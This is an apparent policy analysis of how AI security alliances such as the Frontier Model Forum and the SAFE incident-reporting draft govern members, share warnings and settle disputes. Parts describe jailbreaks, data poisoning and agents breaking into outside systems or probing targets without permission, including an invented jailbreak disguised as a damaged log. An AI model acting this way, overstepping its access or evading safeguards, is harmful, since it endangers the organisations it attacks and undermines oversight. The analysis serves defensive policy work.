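Most of these criteria require judgement, such as whether a firm's evidence of "proven ability" is good enough. The FMF's pages on governance and membership do not specify who makes that judgement. They also omit the fee, the number of seats per member, the quorum, the voting threshold and any procedure for expulsion. If admission has to be unanimous, a single member, such as the applicant's closest competitor, could block it.

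The AI Alliance consists of two linked non-profits. One is a charity that coordinates research and distributes open AI software, data and models. The other is a trade association, which can lobby and set commercial practices or standards. Each has its own board for finance, legal matters and general oversight. This separation keeps lobbying out of the charity, but it protects members from one another only if different people sit on the two boards. The alliance's governance summary does not list who sits on either board.

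Below the boards, a steering committee advises on strategy, and other committees handle operations and fundraising. Project leaders make the daily technical decisions. The alliance's control over a project depends on the project's type. A "managed" project belongs to the alliance, and the relevant board or its delegates must approve its entry and exit. A "supported" project also needs their approval, but a member company still runs it, and the alliance can withdraw its help at its discretion. A "member" project stays entirely with the member.

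This arrangement avoids many fights over votes, because a company can take part and still keep control of its software. However, it gives the alliance little power over work that only one member controls. If a member breaks the openness requirements of a supported project, the alliance can "rally the community" and seek a remedy, which its boards or their delegates must approve. To become a member, an organisation must be an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of the programme. The summary does not give thresholds, a quorum or details of how the alliance admits or expels members.

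### Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance

More is public about what Akrites members contribute than about how they make decisions. Each member lends one to 10 engineers and pays a fee in one of three tiers (Associate, General or Premier), which carry different benefits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. OpenSSF uses the same tier names and shares a chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, with Akrites, so Akrites may well guarantee board seats to Premier members too. But neither the Linux Foundation's launch announcement nor Akrites' accompanying open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, contains a board list or voting rules.

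The Open Secure AI Alliance has the same gap. Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation in September 2026. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) welcomed the move and called it "a little troubling" that one company had largely directed the alliance. At that time, the alliance's website had an invitation to join and a link to the draft SAFE scheme, but no charter, board list or voting rules. Applicants may see rules that the website leaves out, because Linux Foundation projects can attach their charters to the agreement that new members sign, as OpenSSF does.

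If the alliance copied OpenSSF's charter, Nvidia could have one vote, like every other Premier Member. Smaller members would have less say. If 20 of 120 members paid for Premier seats and the other 100 were General Members, the board would have up to 26 seats, and the General Members would elect three of them.

| Group | Board seats | Quorum and threshold | Admission | Changes to the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
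| OpenSSF | Every Premier Member, one to three for General Members, three others | Half of those in good standing; simple majority | Open to all that meet the requirements | Board majority and the Linux Foundation |
| CoSAI | Sponsors | Under OASIS's Open Project Rules | Through sponsorship | No clause in the charter |
| Frontier Model Forum | Representatives of members | Not given | Published criteria, but not who applies them | Not given |
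| AI Alliance | Two boards, seats not given | Not given | For "anchor sponsors", procedure not given | Not given |
| Akrites | Not given | Not given | For those that give engineers or money | Not given |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Not given | Not given | Open to industry, researchers and governments | Not given |

"Not given" in the table means the rule is missing from the public documents described above. Keeping a software flaw secret protects users while engineers write a fix, but it is harder to see whom a secret voting threshold protects. A company deciding whether to send warnings to Akrites can ask for the rules before it signs, but customers and the maintainers of affected software don't get that chance.

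### Four kinds of veto

The power to stop a decision can come from a written veto, a unanimity clause, a blocking minority, or control of an alliance's money, name or staff.

OpenSSF's charter gives a veto to its host, the Linux Foundation, but not to any member. The Linux Foundation can refuse an amendment even if every board member supports it, and it must also approve the board's policies and procedures. This can protect small members. If the Premier Members used their majority to give themselves two votes each, the Linux Foundation could stop them. But it could also stop a reform that most members want, since the charter sets no deadline for its answer and lists no grounds for refusal.

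OpenSSF's charter has no unanimity clause. It sets consensus as the ideal, but the board can vote as soon as consensus fails, so a single objector can do little more than delay a decision. The FMF has not published its voting threshold. This matters more than most of the other gaps in the published rules because the FMF's board is made up of six competitors, and a unanimity clause would let any of them block a warning about its own model.

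Lower down in OpenSSF, a working group's charter lets a minority of maintainers (the people who lead the group) block a vote to remove a colleague. The vote needs two thirds of the other maintainers, so if there are six others, any three can block it. Even then, a majority of the other contributors can remove the maintainer, and so can OpenSSF's senior staff if the maintainer has broken the code of conduct.

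Members can also block a vote by staying away. On a board of 20, a meeting has no quorum if 11 members are absent. This works poorly as a long-term tactic under OpenSSF's attendance rule, because members that miss more than half of the meetings lose their votes and no longer count towards the quorum. Since the 2024 change, members can't block an ordinary online vote this way, because once a week has passed, not voting helps the committee that made the proposal.

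An organisation that controls an alliance's money, name or staff has power over it without needing a vote. The Linux Foundation has custody of OpenSSF's funds and "final authority" over their use, and it or an affiliate must own the trademarks. It also charges an administration fee of 9% on the first $1 million raised each year and 6% on the rest. If twelve Premier Members bring in $3 million, the Linux Foundation keeps $210,000. A board that quarrelled with its host could leave, but it would lose the name and need the host's consent to take the money. It could still take most of the work, because OpenSSF and CoSAI both publish code under licences that let anyone copy and develop it. Dissatisfied members can therefore continue a project elsewhere under a new name.

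When a company has founded an alliance, moving these assets to a neutral host takes away a strong source of its control. The host also has large paying members, and a Platinum member of the Linux Foundation pays $500,000 a year. OpenSSF's members must follow policies adopted by the Linux Foundation's board as well as OpenSSF's own.

Members can use money and staff in the same way. OpenSSF makes this harder by refusing refunds and requiring members to give notice by 1 December if they don't want to renew for the following year. A threat to leave is therefore effective mainly once a year, and more effective when fewer members pay. Each Premier Member supplies about 8% of the Premier fees if there are twelve of them and 25% if there are four.

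Borrowed engineers may be harder to replace than fees. If one of Akrites' 19 founders lent ten engineers and the others lent one each, that founder would supply 10 of the team's 28 engineers, more than a third. If it recalled them during a wave of new flaws, repairs would slow down at once, whatever its share of the votes. An agreement could reduce this risk by setting a minimum period for each loan and limiting any one company's share of the team.

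### Tests of balance and dominance

Standards bodies have long dealt with industries that try to write their own rules. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits organisations that write US standards. Its *Essential Requirements* include two relevant tests for a consensus body, the group that votes on a standard.

For the balance test, an organisation groups voters by interest and has to consider at least three categories, which are producers, users and people with a general interest. Traditionally, no category should have more than a third of the members for safety-related standards. For other standards, no category should have a majority. On a body of 20, one category can have at most six seats under the stricter limit and ten under the looser one.

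The two limits fit common voting thresholds. If no category has more than a third of the seats, no single category can block a two-thirds vote, because the others together have at least two thirds. A category with a third can still block any decision that needs three quarters. If no category has more than half the seats, none can win a majority vote alone, but a category with exactly half can block one.

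Lack of dominance is judged by conduct and has no numerical threshold. A person, company or interest category dominates if it uses superior strength, leverage or representation to prevent fair consideration of other views. ANSI requires a test for dominance only when an affected party claims in writing that it has occurred. A firm with several seats could pass this test, and a firm with one seat could fail it if its staff wrote every draft and ignored all comments.

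Few AI alliances publish a board list that an outsider can check against these tests, but LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella organisation for open-source AI and data projects, does. It is not a security alliance and ANSI's tests don't bind it, but the Linux Foundation also hosts Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance. LF AI & Data's *Governing Board* lists eight people. Two are from Red Hat, one is from IBM, which owns Red Hat, and the others are from Databricks, Futurewei, Huawei, Nvidia and ZTE.

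All eight board members work for technology companies. If they all count as producers, one category has every seat and the board fails both balance limits. With narrower categories, IBM, Red Hat and Databricks could form a software category with four seats, Huawei, ZTE and Futurewei (Huawei's US research company) could form a telecoms category with three, and Nvidia would have one seat as a chip maker. No category would then have a majority, although two would still exceed a third. The result can therefore depend on who defines the categories, and at an alliance this would often be the board itself.

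Counting seats by corporate owner is harder to manipulate. IBM and Red Hat have three of the eight seats, and Huawei and Futurewei have two. One of Red Hat's two representatives sits on the board as chair of the technical council. Under OpenSSF's limit of two votes per corporate group, that seat would lose its vote, leaving seven votes if everyone else has one. The IBM and Huawei groups would have two votes each, which together would be a majority. A limit on each group's votes can therefore stop one group from dominating a small board but still allow two to dominate it together.

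One more seat can change this. By June 2026, LF AI & Data's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff* listed Stephen Chin of the database company Neo4j as a representative of the General Members. If nobody had left the board, the two groups would have four of eight votes under OpenSSF's rule, one short of a majority. The extra seat doesn't improve the balance between producers and users, because Neo4j also sells software.

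ANSI designed its tests for groups that vote on standards, and it would be unreasonable to apply them to every board that approves a budget or hires staff. They are better suited to an alliance that writes rules for others to follow, as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would. So far, all three of SAFA's planners are producers. Because its standards would concern safety, ANSI's stricter limit would allow AI developers no more than a third of the votes. The FMF could not meet that limit while remaining a club of frontier developers. Such a club could still exchange warnings among its members and leave the standards to a more balanced body.

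### Equal votes and the firms that pay most

A company that pays $250,000 for a Premier seat has one vote on OpenSSF's board, the same as the representative of the technical contributors, who don't have to pay anything. A firm with a large security budget might well question funding a group that can outvote it when it could spend the money on its own programme. If enough large firms decide to do that, the remaining members will still have equal votes, but the group will have very little money to spend.

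Votes in proportion to fees would satisfy such a firm, but the Banzhaf index shows that they can give it far more power than its share of the budget suggests. OpenSSF instead separates decisions about money from technical decisions. According to OpenSSF, its governing board oversees the budget and legal matters, and its Technical Advisory Council is responsible for the technical projects. The firms that pay have most of the seats on the governing board but much less say over the engineering, where their fees are not a good reason to defer to them.

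The council has nine voting members. Active contributors elect six for staggered two-year terms, and the board appoints three for one year. Contributors don't have to work for a member company. No corporate group may have more than two voting seats, so at least three groups would have to combine to reach a majority of five. The board's three appointees would need the votes of two elected members. These written protections are solid, but they depend on who contributes. If most active contributors work for large members, they can win the elected seats as well.

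The separation answers much of the objection. A large firm gets a guaranteed seat, access to private board meetings and a place on any committee it chooses, none of which a small General Member can count on. If the board approves the fundraising plan, the firm can also offer extra money for a particular technical project without gaining more votes. The projects that generous members like may then grow faster than those the council considers urgent.

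The board can still influence technical decisions through funding. The council can approve a project and recommend that the board fund it, but it cannot require the board to do so. The board can therefore leave a project it dislikes unfunded without voting on its technical merits. Giving the council a fixed annual sum to spend as it chose would reduce this problem, but OpenSSF's charter does not provide one.

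The charter also no longer requires meetings to be public. The 2023 version required the council, working groups and projects to meet in public except in special circumstances. The 2024 version leaves the council to document its own procedures. OpenSSF describes the council's meetings as generally open, so the practice may not have changed much, but outsiders could no longer cite the charter if meetings were closed.

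A warning about a member's AI model could fall to either the engineers or the board. Engineers are best placed to judge whether the danger is real and what defenders need to know. But the member's lawyers may call the warning a legal risk, and at OpenSSF the board handles legal matters in consultation with the Linux Foundation. A decision the engineers could have made in an afternoon might then wait for a board meeting, which requires seven days' notice. The company concerned might have bought a seat on that board, and OpenSSF's charter does not require a member with a direct stake to sit out the vote. An alliance that copies the charter to exchange warnings would have to add that requirement, along with a rule on which body decides whether a warning goes out and how long that body may take.

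## What sharing agreements let members exchange and use

A firm that receives a competitor's warning learns something it could use against that competitor. Sharing agreements reduce this risk by limiting what information they cover and how members may use it. The two AI schemes with the most public detail differ greatly. Under the FMF's agreement of March 2025, six large developers can choose to share a narrow range of information. The SAFE draft of August 2026 would require a larger and more varied membership to report certain incidents by fixed deadlines.

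### What FMF members may share

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information.

*Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* are ways to make a frontier model unsafe, insecure or unreliable. They include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A firm might report that its model answers dangerous questions if a user splits them across several languages.

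*Threats* are people who try to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use. A firm that catches a criminal group using employees' passwords to try to steal a model could send the other members the internet addresses the group uses.

*Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control. For example, a firm might tell the other members that its newest model can break into a well-defended network on its own. This is probably the hardest kind of report to send, because it carries the danger described in Ding's model of warnings.

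The categories leave out a great deal. A fraudster who uses a model to write scam letters, without getting around its safeguards, probably falls outside all three. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams that work on the same severe risks, and that a vague mandate would leave them with too many reports they can't use. A narrow list also helps with competition law, because it gives members no reason to discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

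Sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold information about its worst flaw without breaking the agreement. The Cyber Threat Alliance makes access depend on contributions, but the FMF's public summary describes no such rule. The main check on free riding is therefore that the six firms have to keep dealing with one another, which works only if they notice when one of them holds something back.

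### The nine permitted uses

The FMF's May 2026 brief lists nine things recipients may do with what they learn. The examples below are invented.

| Permitted use | What a recipient might do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Set an alarm for internet addresses that a hostile group uses |
| Safe development of models | Generate examples of a jailbreak and train its own model to refuse them |
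| Incident response | Plan how to cut off an agent that starts attacking outside systems |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to the tests it runs before each release |
| Safeguards | Adjust an input filter to catch the jailbreak |
| Safety research | Study why one trick works on several companies' models |
| Safety guidance development | Change its internal rule on who may approve hacking tests |
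| Monitoring and detection systems | Search its usage logs for accounts that behave like the attackers |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for a flaw that another member found |

All nine uses serve safety or security, so a recipient's sales staff may not tell customers that a rival's model was jailbroken, and its researchers may not use a report on a dangerous capability to build the same capability faster. Vulnerability assessments cover only the recipient's own systems, so this use would not let a firm try the jailbreak on a third company's model. The list does not include warning customers, briefing a government or publishing, so a recipient presumably needs the sender's consent to do any of these.

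The distinction between safety work and product work is hard to enforce. The safety research that the FMF permits includes capability evaluations, and a test of how well a model can hack measures both danger and progress. If a competitor releases a better hacking model six months after receiving a report, the sender would struggle to prove that the report helped.

A limit on use also cannot make an executive forget that a rival's model can do something that seemed years away. Some commercial confidentiality agreements contain a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember. Such a clause would defeat the purpose of the limit. Members could reduce the problem by sending reports only to safety and security teams, not to the people who plan new models. The FMF's narrow scope makes this easier because these teams are the main users of the information.

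### What SAFE members would have to report

SAFE would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers, operators of essential services, and government and standards organisations, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote the draft.

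Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of event that members would have to report: an AI system entering or exploiting another organisation's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. For example, if a tester sees an agent scanning a bank's real server, suspects a mistake and lets the test continue, the tester's company would have to report it even if the agent never got in.

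Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. He says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that ordinary systems for disclosing software flaws don't suit such cases, since there is often no patch to issue.

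The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company may have told its agent that every computer in a test was a dummy, but if one was real, its owner has still suffered a break-in. The mistake may explain the incident, but the company must still report it. If intent did matter, the company would have to judge what it had believed or what its model had treated as true, and outsiders could rarely check the answer. The rule will bring in some reports of innocent mistakes, which is a minor drawback if the reports are used only for learning and a more serious one if they can end up in court.

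Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues in its *SAFE Explained* that the scheme should extend beyond harm to outsiders. He says that most AI activity takes place within a company's own systems and that an incident is sometimes something the AI failed to do. Under Axios' list, it is unclear whether a company would have to tell anyone if its agent deleted the company's backups. Other companies could learn from such a report, but a duty to report every internal failure would produce a flood of reports and discourage many firms from joining, so voluntary reporting would suit these cases better.

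Joining SAFE is voluntary, as Mitiga says, but companies that join would accept the duties Axios describes. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE's purpose as learning rather than blame or enforcement and mentions no penalty for members that fail to report.

### The evidence members would keep

After an incident, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). THE Journal's examples include the prompts the agent received, a log of its steps, its calls to other software, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the credentials it used, human approvals, and a full timeline.

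A reviewer could use these records to work out whether the agent ignored a limit, an employee approved a dangerous step or a supplier left a network open. As part of the proposed review, the reviewer would check whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tool provider had undermined a safeguard the company relied on.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. But airlines must carry recorders that meet a common standard, whereas an AI company decides what its harness logs. TinyFish argues that the evidence list therefore determines which incidents the scheme can examine. If a company kept no traces, there may be nothing to analyse. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, suggests that companies ask how much of this evidence they could produce if an agent had gone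 rogue yesterday.

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. If an agent had reached real systems by accident, they might recommend blocking all network connections except approved ones, listing the targets an agent may touch, and having someone independent check that the test environment is sealed. They might also recommend monitoring the agent live and stopping it automatically when its permissions are unclear. Other companies could adopt these measures without knowing whose agent was involved.

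### Deadlines from discovery to repair

A member would first notify the affected organisations as soon as possible. It would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

This order lets victims protect themselves before the public hears of the incident. The FMF's brief warns that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if firms are expected to have already found the root cause. SAFE avoids much of this problem by asking only for an initial report after four business days.

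The 30-day deadline is flexible because publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that fears a lawsuit can nearly always find a legal reason to wait, so someone outside the company would need to judge whether the reason is good enough.

Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive specifies whether the deadlines run from the event or from its discovery. If they had run from the event, Anthropic would have missed both the four-day and 30-day deadlines for its April incident before it knew that anything had happened. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it benefits companies that put little effort into detecting incidents.

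### Who controls the lessons

According to a machine-written article, the draft also lets the affected organisation correct errors in the findings but not veto the lessons. The Linux Foundation's announcement and the reports by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive do not mention this rule, so it remains unconfirmed. The announcement makes the broader point that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings.

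Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, recommended something very similar in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He would let the organisation involved correct errors and point out concrete risks, but not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. Otherwise, a company could block the publication of lessons that embarrass it. A company could also hold up publication for months by repeatedly sending corrections. SAFE could prevent this by setting a deadline for corrections, then publishing with the company's objections attached.

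Accascina worries more that the lessons will stay inside the membership. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can build AI, and if outsiders keep repeating mistakes that members already understand, members will eventually suffer too. He proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing lessons by default, with narrow, documented, time-limited and reviewable exceptions. He also wants international public bodies to help define incident categories, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

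The drafters have partly done this. The Linux Foundation expects SAFE to publish tests, detection rules and guidance "where appropriate", and the Open Secure AI Alliance promises on its website to turn discoveries into protections that everyone can use. But "where appropriate" lets whoever runs the exchange decide what to publish. Under Accascina's default, that person would have to justify each refusal to publish.

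### Records that can end up in court

The most serious criticism of SAFE is that it could expose companies to legal risk. SAFE gives companies no immunity for what they report, and according to TinyFish, the draft expressly preserves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties. A company that keeps detailed records so that others can learn from them may therefore have to hand them to an opponent's lawyers. TinyFish also objects that the reports would go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent body. SAFE's drafters modelled their scheme on NASA's aviation reporting system, which has an independent recipient and gives pilots some protection from penalties.

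Justin Philip Flores raised the same problem in a comment on Accascina's article. He wrote that pilots file reports partly because it gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same after the incidents of summer 2026. Accascina replied that this was a very good point and that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. Nvidia's Julien Soriano was more confident, telling Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

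Soriano's reply is weak evidence, because a company gives up nothing by supporting a draft. But critics can overstate how much SAFE would add to a company's legal risk after a serious break-in, because American companies that expect a lawsuit already have to preserve relevant evidence, whether or not they belong to an exchange. The added risk is greatest for near misses, because outsiders may not know that anything happened, and the report may be the first document a lawyer could ask for. The lack of immunity is therefore likely to discourage near-miss reports, which Krell considers the most valuable.

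Parnes argues that SAFE can work only as a scheme for learning, in which engineers rather than lawyers lead the discussion. He contrasts it with the US rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose serious cyber incidents, which he thinks encourages them to disclose the minimum. SAFE's own four-day report could also be reduced to the minimum, and so become less useful, if every company's lawyers edit it first.

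In early September 2026, a month after publication, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. By early December, the alliance had apparently not announced adopting or revising it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no duties under the August draft because they were not members, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted it.

### Labels for passing information on

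Security teams often label a warning under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely the recipient may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it from the sender |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
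| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient that wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. If a firm receives a jailbreak marked RED in a meeting, the people in the room may not forward it even to their own engineers. AMBER+STRICT would let them pass it to the engineers, who could then repair the firm's model. Plain AMBER also allows sharing with clients who need to know, which is risky when the recipient is a cloud company with thousands of business clients, since many of them could plausibly qualify.

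The labels limit who may see a warning, but not how recipients may use it. A salesperson who properly received a GREEN report could use it to disparage a rival unless the sharing agreement also restricted its use. TLP is not itself a contract, so an alliance that wants to act against members that ignore the labels has to include them in its sharing agreement. Neither the FMF's summary nor the Linux Foundation's announcement of SAFE mentions TLP.

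Labels also don't settle whether members may release defences built from restricted information. Suppose a firm uses an AMBER+STRICT warning to build a filter and sells the filter to its customers. The customers never see the warning, but a clever one may work out the jailbreak by testing what the filter blocks. An agreement should specify whether such releases are allowed and whether the sender may ask for a delay.

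### Anonymity, governments, ownership and leaving

A sender may want to hide its name as well as limit who sees the warning. It can submit the warning anonymously, so that even the host doesn't know who sent it, or confidentially, so that the host knows but doesn't tell the members. Confidential submission is usually more practical for an alliance, because the host can ask follow-up questions, reject false reports from a rival and give the sender credit for contributing.

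Removing names doesn't conceal the sender well in a group as small as the FMF. Each recipient knows that the report came from one of five other firms, and a description of an unreleased model could identify which one. SAFE would have more members, and TinyFish notes that SAFE's drafters list removing identities as a design principle. But after a break-in, the company involved would still have to notify the victim and, in most cases, publish a factual report within 30 days. SAFE could therefore keep names out of near-miss reports much more easily than out of reports on break-ins.

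Both schemes leave much about government access unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began by sharing only among member firms, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. The SAFE draft would let government agencies take part as "non-controlling observers". That phrase keeps them from running the exchange but leaves unclear whether they may read confidential reports. If they may, a regulator could discover a violation in a report that a company shared for learning purposes. Sharing agreements can give observers the lessons from reports without the reports themselves. They can also require a member that receives a court order for another member's information to warn that member before disclosing it, if the law allows, so that it can object.

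An agreement should also settle who owns the information. Usually the sender keeps its rights in a report and lets the other members use it for the agreed purposes. Ownership is harder to settle when recipients build something from the report. If firm B patented a defence based on firm A's warning, A might have to pay to use a solution to its own problem. Members can prevent this by agreeing not to enforce such patents against one another. Accascina calls the evidence accumulated in members' reports SAFE's most valuable asset, so the agreement should also specify what happens to it if the exchange closes or moves to another host.

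An agreement can require a departing member to delete reports and keep their contents secret, but it can't sensibly require the firm to undo repairs it made using them. The FMF, for example, lets members use shared information to make training examples, and a firm can't easily remove what a model has learned from those examples. It makes more sense to let a former member keep its existing safeguards while the duty of confidentiality continues. SAFE would also need a rule for members that leave during an incident, or a company could resign on the third day to avoid the report due on the fourth. The public descriptions of the two schemes do not include terms on ownership or leaving.

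### One jailbreak under both schemes

Suppose a version of SAFE has been adopted, and firm A belongs to both it and the FMF. On Monday 1 March 2027, one of A's testers finds that a message disguised as a damaged computer log makes the firm's model ignore its limits on hacking.

Under the FMF's agreement, Firm A may share the jailbreak but doesn't have to. On 3 March it decides to share it and marks the report AMBER+STRICT. The other five members learn how the jailbreak works and which safeguard failed. Firm B tries the jailbreak on its own model, finds it works there too, and adjusts its filters. B may also add the jailbreak to its tests and search its logs for earlier attempts, but it is not allowed to tell customers about A's flaw.

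Firm D, a smaller developer outside the FMF, has a model with the same weakness but is not told about it. Developers can also miss flaws that independent researchers find, because these researchers often report a flaw to one developer when it affects several, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). The paper proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report on to every affected company. If the research group Transluce had found the jailbreak and it worked on almost any request, Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* would generally have called for warning developers before publication, which would have given D a better chance of hearing about it.

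SAFE does not clearly help D at this point either. A jailbreak found in a laboratory is not one of the three reportable events that Axios lists, and whether it counts as a near miss would depend on the final definition. That changes on Monday 15 March, when an attacker uses the jailbreak to make A's agent break into a hospital's computers. A discovers the break-in the same day, and the clock in the table is assumed to start then.

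| Deadline | Who learns | What they learn | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | The hospital | That A's agent broke in | Secure its systems, tell a regulator, sue A |
| 18 March | Customers with exposed data | That the agent exposed their data | Protect their accounts, take legal action |
| 19 March | SAFE | A's confidential first report | Look for patterns and recommend safeguards |
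| 14 April | The public, unless A has grounds to wait | The preliminary facts | Use them freely |
| 13 June | SAFE, and perhaps the public | What A has repaired | Check the repairs against SAFE's advice |

D therefore first learns of the problem from A's public report, which may appear 44 days after A found the jailbreak and 42 days after B received it. Even then, A would probably leave out the exact message, because attackers would read the report too. D needs a test or detection rule that works without revealing that message. The SAFE draft provides for such tools, but the reported timetable sets no deadline for publishing them.

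B knew about the jailbreak from 3 March and might have guessed that D's model had the same flaw, so it could have warned D much earlier with A's permission. B needed permission because warning D is not among the FMF's nine permitted uses, and the AMBER+STRICT label also forbids it. The FMF's public summary gives no deadline for A to answer such a request.

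## What written procedures say about disputes

If firm B had warned D without permission, A could have accused B of leaking, and somebody would have had to decide whether B broke the agreement. An alliance can expect at least six such disputes. The examples below are invented.

| Dispute | Example | What the decider must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a flaw is real | A tester reports a jailbreak and the developer calls it harmless | Whether the attack works, and under what conditions |
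| Who caused an incident | An agent breaks into a bank, and its developer blames a test company's open network | What the logs of both companies contain |
| When to publish | One firm wants 90 days for a repair, another wants to warn its customers today | How close the repair is, and whether attackers already know |
| Misuse or leaking | A recipient's sales staff quote a confidential report | Who had access and what they did with it |
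| Unequal contribution | A firm reads every report and sends only trivial ones | What its reports were worth to the others |
| Refusal or expulsion | A board turns down a competitor | Whether the board applied its criteria equally |

An engineer can often tell within a day whether a jailbreak works, but that skill is little help in judging whether a board treated an applicant fairly. The rules therefore have to cover who decides each kind of dispute. They also have to cover what happens until the decision, because a delay can benefit one side. Information stays secret while members argue about publishing it, which favors the firm that wants secrecy. During an expulsion dispute, whether the accused firm keeps receiving warnings depends on whether the board may suspend it first.

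Several older organisations in which competitors work together have published their answers.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time limits | Strongest outcome | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | Its staff, then its board | None in the rules for open projects | Reversal of a decision | No outside body named in those rules |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Four levels, from a group's chair to the Internet Architecture Board | Two months to appeal, none for the answer | Annulment of a decision | Internet Society trustees, if the rules themselves are unfair |
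| CVE Program | The issuer, then up to three higher levels | 3 + 5 business days in the 2022 policy | An entry added or changed against the issuer's wishes | Nobody above the Council of Roots |
| ANSI-accredited bodies | The body's own panel, then ANSI | Set partly by each body | Loss of national-standard status | ANSI, on procedure only |
| FINRA discipline | A hearing panel, then a national council | 25 days to appeal | Expulsion | The SEC, then a federal court |
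| FINRA arbitration | Arbitrators from the industry | Six years to bring a claim | Damages | A court, on narrow grounds |

### Appeals at OASIS and the IETF

CoSAI takes its dispute procedure from its host, OASIS. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), the chairs may not arrange a meeting or decision to exclude a board member or contributor. Anyone they exclude can appeal to the project administrator, whom OASIS designates. A party that disagrees with the administrator can then use OASIS's appeals process for technical committees.

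That process can end at OASIS's board of directors. In 2013 OASIS staff ruled on a complaint about the scope of TOSCA, a committee that was writing a standard for cloud applications. Chapman, an Oracle employee, and Durusau asked the board to reverse the ruling. They argued that the committee's leaders had copied text from the list of excluded subjects into the list of included ones and called the change a clarification. Ings (2013), an IBM employee, had earlier cited due process on the board's mailing list and expected not to study the details until somebody filed a formal appeal. Such restraint is proper in a judge, but IBM and Oracle both sold cloud software. A board drawn from member companies will often include a competitor of one side.

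CoSAI could have the same dispute. Its charter excludes malware generation and several other subjects, and OASIS lets a project's governing board amend the scope only to narrow it or to remove an ambiguity. A majority that wanted to take up an excluded subject might present the change as removing an ambiguity.

The OASIS open-project rules let the governing board remove a chair or a maintainer, but do not provide for fines or for expelling a sponsor. They forbid deleting contributed material. If a contributor posted a rival's secret, the rival would probably need legal grounds to get OASIS to remove it.

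The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has individual participants instead of member companies, although many of them work for companies with a stake in the result. Scott Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (1996) describes how they can appeal. A participant may object that a working group ignored their view or made a technical choice that endangers the standard. The objection goes first to the working group's chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the steering group, which includes all the area directors, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. The Board can annul a steering group decision and recommend what the steering group should do, but it cannot substitute its own decision.

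An appeal must start within two months of the decision becoming public, but the people who hear it need only answer within a "reasonable" time. The area director who rejected the complaint also belongs to the steering group that hears the next appeal, so the case may not reach an uninvolved body until the fourth step. An alliance of six firms that copied this procedure would run out of uninvolved people well before the last step.

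### Contested entries in the CVE list

The CVE Program gives publicly known software flaws standard numbers, which security teams use to track which ones they need to fix. Nearly 500 organisations can issue the numbers. Many of them make software, so a company is often the first to decide whether a flaw in its own product gets a number.

In the CVE Program, anyone who disagrees with a decision can take the case to a supervising organisation called a Root, then to a top-level Root, and finally to the Council of Roots, which may decline to hear it. The program publishes its dispute policy alongside its *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025). Under the 2022 version of the policy, the issuer had three business days to acknowledge a complaint and five more to decide it. If the issuer extended that time by more than 15 business days, the complainant could go to the next level, which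 followed the same steps. A new version took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules* (2025).

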